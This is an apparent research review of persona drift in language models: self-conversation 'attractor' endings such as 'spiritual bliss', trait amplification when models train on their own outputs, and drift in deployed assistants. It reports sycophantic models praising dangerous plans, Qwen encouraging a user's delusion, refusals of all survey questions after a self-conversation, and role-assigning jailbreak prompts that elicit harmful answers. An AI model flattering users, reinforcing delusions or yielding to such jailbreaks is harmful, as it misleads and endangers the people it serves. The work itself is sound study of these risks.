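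Text that avoided collapse did not necessarily move forward. Among the long passages that hadn't collapsed, GPT-5-mini rated forward movement at about 2.8 out of 10 with regulation and 2.7 with standard decoding at the higher temperature. A 3 on its scoring guide means minimal advancement. Another judge model gave higher scores, between 6 and 7. Neither model's scores showed a reliable difference between regulation and standard decoding.

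The two accounts are compatible. In both, the accumulated past gains too much influence over the next token, and induction heads could be one way this happens. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii tested single continuous texts, not rewriting or conversation, and their results can't be carried over to personas. They chose the threshold of 0.8 partly to preserve moderately persistent features such as topic and style, so a loop under regulation might stop repeating itself and still settle into the same voice.

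Researchers could test this by running the single-speaker loop on an open model under standard decoding, with regulation, and with random damping. Lowering the threshold in steps would show whether the voice starts to vary before the text becomes incoherent.

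## Identifying the persona on which the loop settles

Embeddings can show that runs have settled in the same region without showing what the text there sounds like. To find out, a researcher has to read the endings, name them and count how many runs reach each one. The best-known examples come from two copies of one model talking with no task. (Ko and Geiping's debates also paired copies, but each had a set topic and opposing positions.)

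### Turning final texts into labels

The last message of a conversation is often only a goodbye or an emoji, so it helps to label both the final few turns of each run and the last few turns before the first farewell. The final turns show where the run stopped changing, but the persona's voice is usually easier to judge in the earlier ones.

Clustering the embeddings of these stretches suggests which categories to use. The clusters should come from the loop's own text, because adding a question can create clusters. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a forum post, gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long user conversations and asked after each which part felt "most alive". Four methods all found five clusters in the answers, but they used the same compressed embeddings, so their agreement is weak support. One cluster was sensual, and about a fifth of the conversations were nearly pornographic. A commenter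 suggested asking a very different question to see whether the same clusters would appear.

The researcher then reads samples from each cluster, defines the categories, and fixes the definitions before labelling the remaining runs. A judge model can do most of the labelling if its prompt doesn't reveal which model wrote the text or which ending the researcher expects. The categories should include "no persona left", "still changing" and "other", or the judge will assign such runs to the nearest persona.

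A person should also label about 100 texts without seeing the judge's answers. This check matters most for rare endings. If the judge mislabels 5 per cent of other endings as persona A, a model that never ends in A will appear to do so in 5 per cent of runs. With the same error rate, a true share of 50 per cent would appear as 52.5 per cent.

A study should report the share of runs that reach each ending, broken down by starting text, because a single striking run can mislead. In one conversation in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been a human all along. This happened only once, and the message began with what looks like the marker that opens a user's turn, so a commenter suspected a formatting error.

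### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had received only an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and became more spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

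The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives the rate of bliss as about 100 per cent. But the card gives no exact rate for bliss, and its figure of 90 to 100 per cent refers to talk of consciousness. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the experiments recalled that basically all the conversations moved from philosophy through gratitude to something like bliss.

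Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Averages can mislead, however, as with the spiral emoji, which averaged 15 uses per conversation. A single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses, and the emoji appeared in only 16.5 per cent of conversations.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before reaching bliss. In automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it reached bliss within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations. It could therefore reach bliss without an open-ended prompt, though much less often.

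### Two hundred conversations per model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several Claude models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, starting from variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". A dash means the card's text gives no figure.

| Model | Leading topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
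| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Bliss, 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to end, 55% |

Bliss endings disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. A model with no such endings in 200 runs probably has a true rate below 2 per cent in that set-up, so the change since Opus 4.1 is real. The difference between the two 4.6 models is less certain, because sampling error alone could produce a gap of nine percentage points.

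No reported ending is common enough to count as mode collapse, which requires the same ending in at least nine runs out of ten. Each model has a most common ending, but at least a third of its runs end differently. When two copies send each other a single emoji, they have very little voice left, so this ending is closer to a short cycle than to a persona.

The turns before the farewells contain more evidence of a persona. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the two copies of the model asked about each other's experience, doubted whether their own calm was genuine, and wrote a sonnet about questions that lead only to more questions. When they tried to say goodbye, one promised to let the other have the last word, the other thanked it for the gift, and the next message was a turtle emoji.

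The models also differed in their use of emoji. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Older models favoured stars and infinity signs, while Mythos Preview favoured plants, waves and joined hands. Anthropic described these differences as distinct "personalities", but was unsure whether the term applied in a meaningful sense or whether they were just trained habits of style.

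Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, nor its September card for the 5.1 versions lists a section on self-conversations in its table of contents. Mythos Preview's results therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successors.

### Endings across companies and training stages

In February 2026, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* catalogued the endings reached by models from many companies. Each model's endings were roughly consistent across five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 ended up designing systems, while Grok lapsed into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, and after a series of blank messages, one copy remarked that exchanging silence had also become a loop.

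The post also reports tests of how much the prompt could change GPT-5.2's ending. When asked to talk about climbing, the copies began with ordinary questions and ended by repeating that climbing grades vary from gym to gym. In another test, the prompt banned frameworks, numbered versions, decision trees and similar structures. The conversation started naturally with a remark about busy days that all feel alike, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. When the prompt combined the ban with the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing in three runs but diagnosed failed moves in the same step-by-step way. The habit of diagnosing and prescribing persisted when the subject changed, so it is better evidence of a persona than the subject is.

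In the same test on Olmo, the open model family, the endings changed over the course of training. Late in supervised fine-tuning, at step 6,000, all the runs alternated between identical messages, such as offers of help. After direct preference optimisation, the runs contained programming tutorials and fantasy stories and had no clear common ending. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of five runs were meditative, with messages such as "Just being. Together."

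Each stage therefore seems able to change the ending, but five runs per stage are too few to estimate reliably how often each ending occurs. If four of five runs end in meditation, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 99 per cent. The released Olmo models had no single characteristic ending, although some of their conversations got stuck in farewells.

A commenter measured repetition in the post's transcripts by compressing the files, since repetitive text compresses more. The file for Arcee's Trinity Large shrank 57-fold, while those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 shrank 11- or 12-fold.

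### Following conversations towards bliss

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) combined embeddings with fixed labels. Seven models each had five 60-message conversations with a copy of themselves, all opening with "Hello!". The prompt told each copy that it was talking to another AI agent and was free to explore any topic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, assigned each conversation to one of six phases: task-oriented talk, reflection on the conversation, philosophy, gratitude, spiritual expression, and compressed symbols. The researchers counted the last two as bliss. Because a drawn-out goodbye can also shrink to a few symbols, they accepted the compressed-symbols label only if the conversation had stayed in the gratitude phase or later ones for a sustained period before the messages became identical.

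Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Bliss therefore occurs in some models outside the Claude family, but not in every model.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss vanished with the 4.5 generation, most likely because the definitions of bliss differ. Anthropic described it as long strings of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The example from Sonnet 4.5 ends with quiet phrases about peaceful silence and recognition, which fit the phase labels but not Anthropic's description. The prompts also differed, so applying both sets of labels to the same transcripts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

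A more basic weakness of the labels is that they measure only progress towards bliss. One Grok conversation ended with message after message beginning "Let's stay inside the flood docket", each adding another step to an imaginary lawsuit. The run had plainly settled into a pattern, but the judge had no category for it and assigned it to the first phase, task-oriented talk. The study's finding that the other models never settled may therefore mean only that they didn't settle as measured by this scale. The judge's prompt also described bliss as a documented tendency of conversations between AIs, which could have led the judge to find more bliss than it would have with a neutral prompt.

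The embeddings are less independent evidence than they seem. One of the two main directions of variation separated bliss conversations from the others, with a correlation of −0.77 from turn 20 onwards. But differences between models explained 72 per cent of the late variation in that direction. Since most models either consistently reached bliss or consistently didn't, the direction may partly reflect which model was speaking rather than how the conversation ended.

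### Explaining the endings

At least four explanations could account for these results, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Feedback amplifies a small bias | Fresh answers show a weaker form of the ending, and reducing the bias makes it rarer |
| The model returns to base-model behaviour | A base model continues half-finished transcripts in the same way |
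| The model prefers the final state | It reaches the state from varied openings and stays when it could leave |
| The seed instruction invites the ending | Concrete openings lead elsewhere |

The blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues for amplification. It compares the conversations to an image model that repeatedly reworks its own picture until a slight bias towards diversity produces a caricature. The two-persona calculation implies that feedback alone isn't enough to cause this, and that something like sharpening is also needed.

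The initial bias in these experiments was also substantial, since Opus 4 almost always turned to consciousness early on. The no-feedback control would show how much the loop added to this bias.

*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests that feedback might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict with each turn. "Everything is one" has several of these properties to a high degree. Being hard to contradict is the property that best fits other endings. For example, when two copies of GPT-5.2 end up agreeing that gym grades vary, neither is likely to dispute it.

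The February catalogue suggests that a long, strange conversation can move a model so far from its assistant training that it returns to base-model behaviour. Early Olmo checkpoints did repeat themselves heavily, as a base model might, but many of the repeated phrases were an assistant's offers of help, which probably came from fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues also found that different models became easier to tell apart during long conversations, whereas a return to similar behaviour learned from web text should have made them harder to tell apart. The explanation is more plausible for verbatim repetition than for bliss, and nobody has yet reported a direct test with a base model.

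One possible explanation is that the model prefers bliss. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its transcripts, the model described the state as joyous, which a commenter on the forum post took as strong support for this explanation. The post's author replied that a model might describe many states as joyous without steering towards them. Opus 4 also ranked practical tasks highly, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, so a conversation driven by preference might have turned to those instead. But the same list of favourites included a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, which weakens that objection.

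The copies' early exits are better evidence against a preference for bliss. If they had been steering towards it, they would have had a reason to continue past turn seven. The evidence isn't decisive, since ending a conversation politely could be a trained habit that overrides other preferences. A commenter on the February catalogue drew a similar distinction, using the example of a person who keeps eating crisps although they are full and would feel better if they stopped.

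The opening message affects where the loop settles. With the prompt unchanged, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss in all five conversations that opened with "Hello!" and in none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem. If the opening had no effect, a split this complete would occur by chance only about once in 56 tries. This result also counts against the suggestion in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* that bliss reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt.

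But the opening can't be the whole explanation, because the same "Hello!" led Grok to a lawsuit. The current evidence best fits an explanation in which the opening brings out a tendency of the model and feedback strengthens it. A study could separate the effects of the opening and the model by giving every model the same mix of open-ended, practical and fictional openings, with and without a statement that its partner is an AI.

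The rules of the loop probably explain many of the farewells. A chat model normally has to reply to every message, so two copies that have finished talking must keep replying. Emoji, blank messages and repeated goodbyes are some of the few replies that add nothing new. If so, giving Mythos Preview a way to end the conversation should remove most of its circular endings, as early exits removed most of the bliss in Opus 4.

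### Character or persistence

An ending can become common because a model often enters it or because it rarely leaves. As an invented example, suppose that on each turn of ordinary conversation, a model has a 20 per cent chance of starting to discuss consciousness and a 2 per cent chance of starting to exchange emoji. Its chance per turn of returning to ordinary conversation is 40 per cent from the consciousness discussion but only 1 per cent from the emoji exchange. In the long run, it will spend 57 per cent of its turns exchanging emoji, 14 per cent discussing consciousness and 29 per cent in ordinary conversation.

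The share of runs that end in a persona therefore can't show whether that persona is typical of the model or just hard to leave. Estimating how often runs enter and leave it requires labels for every turn, and it helps to start some runs in the style of each known ending. If runs that start with Grok-style lawsuits or GPT-style frameworks drift back to a model's usual voice, the model reaches that voice from a wide range of starting points. If they continue in whatever style they were given, the ending mainly shows that the style persists once it has started.

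A model may also answer differently after a long conversation than in a fresh one. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* gave models a questionnaire with finished conversations still in their context. Six models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they had without a conversation. In a second survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions when its context was empty but refused all of them after talking to a copy of itself.

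Some models also responded safely to harmful requests more often after a conversation, and the increase was larger after bliss. But the conversations with and without bliss came mostly from different models, and an arithmetic conversation also made DeepSeek safer. The change may therefore come from the long conversation rather than the persona at its end. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compare bliss and non-bliss conversations of equal length from the same model, then repeat the requests in a fresh context to see whether the effect disappears.

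## When the samples go back into training

In the loops described so far, the model's weights stayed fixed, so starting a fresh context could remove the effects of the feedback. If each round's outputs instead become training data for the next model, training builds those effects into its weights. They then appear even in a fresh context, and also in the outputs used to train the model after it.

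### Errors of sampling and errors of fitting

A finite sample never exactly matches the distribution it came from, and a model never exactly fits the sample. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first error with a fair die. Suppose someone rolls the die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights it to match those rolls. The probability of a 2 becomes zero and stays zero however often they repeat the process. Any given number has a 16 per cent chance of not appearing in the first ten rolls.

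Personas can disappear in the same way. If each new model exactly copies persona A's share of its training examples, that share eventually reaches 0 or 100 per cent, like the share of heads in Cui and Yu's copying example. This takes longer with more examples. If A's share is p, then p(1 − p) measures how mixed the personas are. With n independent examples per generation, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time, so it halves in about 20 generations with 30 examples and about 700 with 1,000.

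Adding human text to the training data can prevent collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a model repeatedly trained only on synthetic text ends up producing a single outcome, while one trained on a mix of human and synthetic text avoids this if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task.

The effect of incomplete learning depends on which weights training starts from. If each new model starts from the original weights and learns 80 per cent of its predecessor's habit, only about a third of the habit remains after five generations. A model that starts from its predecessor's weights already has the habit, so incomplete learning doesn't weaken it.

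In experiments, outputs often lose variety much faster than the sampling calculation suggests. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces one cause to the random seed. When vLLM, a program for running language models, receives one seed for a whole batch, it gives every request the same random draws. The tokens these draws favour appear at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those tokens more probable, and reusing the seed favours them again.

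When the same seed was reused in every generation, the share of unique four-word sequences from one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations. The share stayed above 95 per cent when the seed changed each generation, and above 99 per cent when each request had its own seed. With the reused seed, one phrase ended up in nearly every sample, which a researcher could easily mistake for an attractor.

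### Seven traits passed from model to model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a persona grows stronger when models train on their predecessors' outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They instilled seven traits, one at a time: a mystical "bliss" tone, sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia shares. The misalignment examples gave reckless financial advice.

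For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers first trained an initial model on a small set of examples of the trait. This trained model then answered open-ended questions about topics such as work and health. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers, had it answer questions, and repeated the cycle. Because every cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text.

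For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 on both the trait and coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

Most traits faded or stayed level, and growth depended on small differences in the amount of data. The luck trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait lasted at least 20 cycles. More data therefore made the copying more reliable without making the trait grow, as we would expect if chance in small samples caused much of the growth.

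The researchers also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

In repeats of chat experiments where a trait had grown, it grew again in 43 of 170 attempts that kept the first trained model but changed the later random seeds. Hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 attempts under the standard procedure, so chance in the later cycles can't explain every case. When the first model was also retrained, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 attempts. But some retrained models never acquired the trait, so this result partly reflects how hard the trait was to instil.

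### Copying a trait or pushing it further

Direct preference optimisation gave a different result. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always liked the newer version better. Training then continued from the latest model's weights. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, bliss and the luck trait grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely changed.

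This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

| Training method | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, chat answers | Rare, fragile growth | Similar pattern for hopelessness |
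| Supervised, documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No significant growth |
| Preference optimisation | Almost no growth | Reliable growth for some traits |

Roe and colleagues attribute amplification mainly to continual training, but the table suggests that continuing from the latest weights isn't enough and that the preference pairs matter too. Supervised training trains the new model to match its predecessor, while a preference pair rewards it for moving away from the rejected answer. If the latest model is slightly more mystical than the initial one, training makes the next model more mystical still. Amplification also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back.

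Preference optimisation penalises movement away from a reference model, but in the continual version the reference was the model at the start of each cycle. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved within each cycle, but not its total movement over many cycles.

### The "natural shield"

The text often got worse as traits were amplified. In one supervised run, the luck score approached its maximum while the answers became mostly lucky emoji. Models with an amplified hopeless trait repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off between trait strength and coherence a natural shield, because a model that can no longer write coherently is unlikely to be useful enough to spread its persona.

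This protection is only partial, because a developer could most easily miss the failures that leave the text coherent. Under continual preference optimisation, coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Some sycophantic models also remained fluent while praising dangerous plans, such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

A model can settle more firmly into a persona while its word choice becomes less predictable. In the preference experiments on luck, the effective number of plausible next tokens rose as the trait grew, then fell sharply in the three runs that lost coherence.

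### Separate runs become more alike

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) examines what happens to language when nobody instils a trait. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, with 50,000 new passages per generation. They restarted each generation from the same base model and ran each condition with five random seeds.

In the training loop, separate runs became more alike as well as narrower. In the unfiltered Llama runs, the divergence between seeds fell from 0.042 to 0.019, where 0 would mean identical distributions. Runs that started from natural text and from artificially regular text ended with similar sentence structure, which suggests an attractor. Kong and colleagues' conversations, which involved no training, also narrowed, but their separate runs stayed well apart.

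This is roughly what the iterated-learning theorem predicts when every learner has the same prior. But the endpoint may not reflect the model's prior accurately. After ten generations, the effective number of sentence constructions was about 11 at a temperature of 1, 9 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.5. Guo and colleagues think that lower temperatures speed up convergence, but sharpening could also have changed the distribution the runs were converging toward.

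They then tested whether selecting the training text would help. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover information from it, whether it was consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. One condition kept the highest-scoring 70 per cent, and another kept a random 70 per cent. The table shows Llama's results after ten generations. Systematicity, which started at 0.41, measures how closely similarity in meaning matches similarity in sentence structure.

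| Measure | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Effective number of constructions | 8.8 | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Random filtering made almost no difference, so the benefit came from which passages were kept rather than how many. A scoring model from a different family gave nearly the same systematicity (0.47). Quality filtering also roughly halved the estimated speed of convergence.

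Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained GPT-2 and four other small models on their own text for ten rounds without restarting. In GPT-2's output, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency and hedges rose by 44 per cent, while question marks fell by 92 per cent and passives by 56 per cent. These measures concern grammar and wording, not persona, but the text's voice changed too. It came to sound more like a formal essay, although nobody had trained the model towards that style.

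### When blends become training data

The diffusion study by Aithal and colleagues shows how interpolation can turn into collapse. After training a model on the grid of 25 clusters, they generated 100,000 points from it, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Each model learned its predecessor's points between clusters as ordinary data, so the gaps filled in. By generation 20, the clusters had nearly merged into one.

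In the experiment with simple shapes, about 5 per cent of the first model's images contained an impossible combination, such as two squares. That share grew roughly exponentially over later generations.

The researchers then removed suspected in-between samples before each round of training, identifying them by how much the model's prediction of the finished sample fluctuated during denoising. On the clusters, this test could detect 96 per cent of the in-between points while keeping 95 per cent of the valid ones. In-between samples stayed much rarer in later generations with this filtering than when samples were removed at random. On handwritten digits, the filtering slowed the loss of image quality.

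Nobody appears to have shown anything comparable for personas in text. Roe and colleagues followed one instilled trait at a time and reported average scores, which can't distinguish a blend from a mixture of separate personas. A direct test would start with a model that writes sometimes as persona A and sometimes as persona B, then count the blended outputs in every generation. One set of runs would remove the blends before training, and another would remove the same number of random outputs. If the personas merged only in the second set, the blends would be causing the merger.

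### Training on an older model's conversations

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures spread beyond one persona. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words, and during training the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

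OpenAI later found many such words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 used them more than its predecessor had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The reused text probably helped spread their use, but OpenAI didn't isolate its effect from that of the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

Filtering out the words that express a trait may not remove the trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to prefer owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the same base model on only the outputs made of digits and punctuation, and repeated this for ten generations. The base model never mentioned owls in its test answers before this training. The first owl-trained model mentioned them in every answer, its immediate successors in 55.6 per cent and the tenth generation in 21.1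 per cent. Two of the three chains were chosen because many of their outputs passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. Testing in a single prompt setting can therefore miss an inherited trait.

A developer training a new model on an older one's conversations is safest starting from a checkpoint saved before the older model acquired its persona. Supervised training from there will probably preserve or weaken the persona, though small datasets make the result less predictable. Repeated preference training on top of the latest release is riskier, especially if users or judges consistently favour a trait such as flattery. Small changes can add up, so the developer should compare each release with the original model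 as well as the previous one.

The developer should also label and limit long conversations that ended in bliss or repeated farewells, because they could teach the new model to write that way in fresh contexts. Selecting for a single quality can also narrow the data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that, in its model of retraining, selecting by several different preferences can maintain several modes. In its experiments, diversity declined quickly when one objective dominated. To find out whether the old conversations changed the persona, the developer can train a second copy of the same checkpoint on an equal amount of human-written dialogue and compare the two models' answers in fresh conversations, with and without the usual system prompt.

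## Judging the stability of a deployed model's persona

A deployed model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so its persona can change only through the text it reads. Results from closed loops apply to a deployment to the extent that the model wrote that text itself.

### Which deployments resemble a closed loop

| Deployment | What the model reads next | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages with no person present | Text written by models | Close |
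| An agent working unattended for hours | Its own notes and actions, plus results from tools | Close if the tools return little new text |
| An assistant that writes its own memory | Its summaries of earlier sessions | Partial, with one round per session |
| A long chat or coding session with a person | The person's messages, tool results and its own replies | Weak |
| Separate questions, each in a fresh context | A new message from a person | None |

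A rough indicator of a persona's stability is how much of each round's new text comes from outside the model. This can mislead, because a search tool returns results for queries the model chose, and a user may pick up the model's tone. An hourly check that reports "no change" adds outside text but gives the model almost nothing to respond to.

People may also matter because, without a human partner, a model's character may converge on whatever its training reinforced most, an idea Ko and Geiping discuss. Two studies of conversations with scripted or simulated users seem to conflict on whether models return to that default or leave it.

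### Assigned personas fade

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. A description of the character stayed in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

Each dialogue contained 102 scripted user messages, and the model's replies accumulated in its context. In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. A judge model rated how well each reply fitted the character. The researchers also cut each dialogue at ten points and asked test questions at each one.

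With ordinary requests, the ratings were clearly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were clearly lower only in the final rounds. The characters' answers to personality questions also became more like those of the same model with no assigned persona. By the end, a search found 41 per cent fewer word patterns that distinguished the two than at the start (95 per cent interval 37 to 46). Personas faded less in larger models, but they still faded in the largest.

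All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the description never dropped out. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews another explanation, which it attributes to earlier work on attention, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. But length can't explain why the interviews preserved the characters better, since that difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues of equal length.

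The content of the requests probably matters, beyond the fact that they were tasks. The ordinary requests included "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", which can lead a model to describe itself as an AI. Once it does, its own history contains a statement that contradicts the character.

### The default persona drifts too

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the persona a model has when nobody assigns one. It uses three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because the method needs access to activations, the internal vectors a model computes as it processes text.

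They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers for each. A judge model removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining ones. They did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

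v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the fully adopted roles)

The projection of a reply's activations onto the axis v measures how assistant-like the reply is. In a separate analysis, the direction along which the roles varied most was similar to v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

When the researchers shifted the models' activations along the axis, away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim a human name or birthplace. With a larger shift, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, a style that also appears in some self-conversations.

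Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing mostly stayed near the assistant end, while those that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI moved away from it. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

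In a two-turn test, the model gave a harmful answer on the second turn more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

### Why both can happen

In both studies, the model moves towards the voice that fits the recent text. In one, the model is assigned a character and moves back towards its default assistant persona when a user asks for something like a recipe. In the other, it starts as the default assistant and moves away from that persona in conversations about grief or machine consciousness.

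Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest user message matters more than the model's earlier position in determining where its next reply falls on the axis. The message's content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The calculation can't fully separate the effects of the message and the earlier position, because it left out the earlier position and users' messages respond to earlier replies.

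In one of their conversations, an assigned persona faded. Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations had returned to the assistant range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts.

If the latest message has this much influence, a closed loop should be less stable than a conversation with a person. In a closed loop, the latest message is the model's own, so a small change of voice makes another in the same direction more likely. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring the axis in such a loop.

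### Long coding sessions

The default persona may be less stable during coding than those short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, some with thousands of steps. At several points in each session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

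A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after real work. In one session of 1,242 turns, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. It averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

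The gap usually appeared by the first measurement and didn't keep growing. Text from other sessions and shuffled text produced similar gaps, so the models seem to react to the presence of real coding work rather than to a slow build-up. Most of the models were reading a transcript that a Claude model had written, so this is weak evidence about self-conditioning.

The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found a gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even on its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. They agreed more on which models drifted most.

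Coding agents periodically replace old text with a summary, a form of memory written by the model. Across the 169 replacements in the sessions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03, so overall the summaries neither removed the drift nor made it worse.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the default persona in place, with a method they call activation capping. It checks each activation vector h and corrects it if its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

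h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0, so nothing changes. The model can therefore vary freely as long as it stays assistant-like enough.

The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in the role-playing data, which was close to the default assistant's average. The researchers applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested it on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role to obtain harmful answers.

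Without capping, between 65 and 89 per cent of the prompts meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, which would still leave more than a quarter of the prompts working. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

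They replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion. The user's messages were the same in both versions, although a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

Capping requires changing a model's activations, which most customers of a commercial model can't do. None of the three models was a leading model at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the tests.

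### Whether drift levels off

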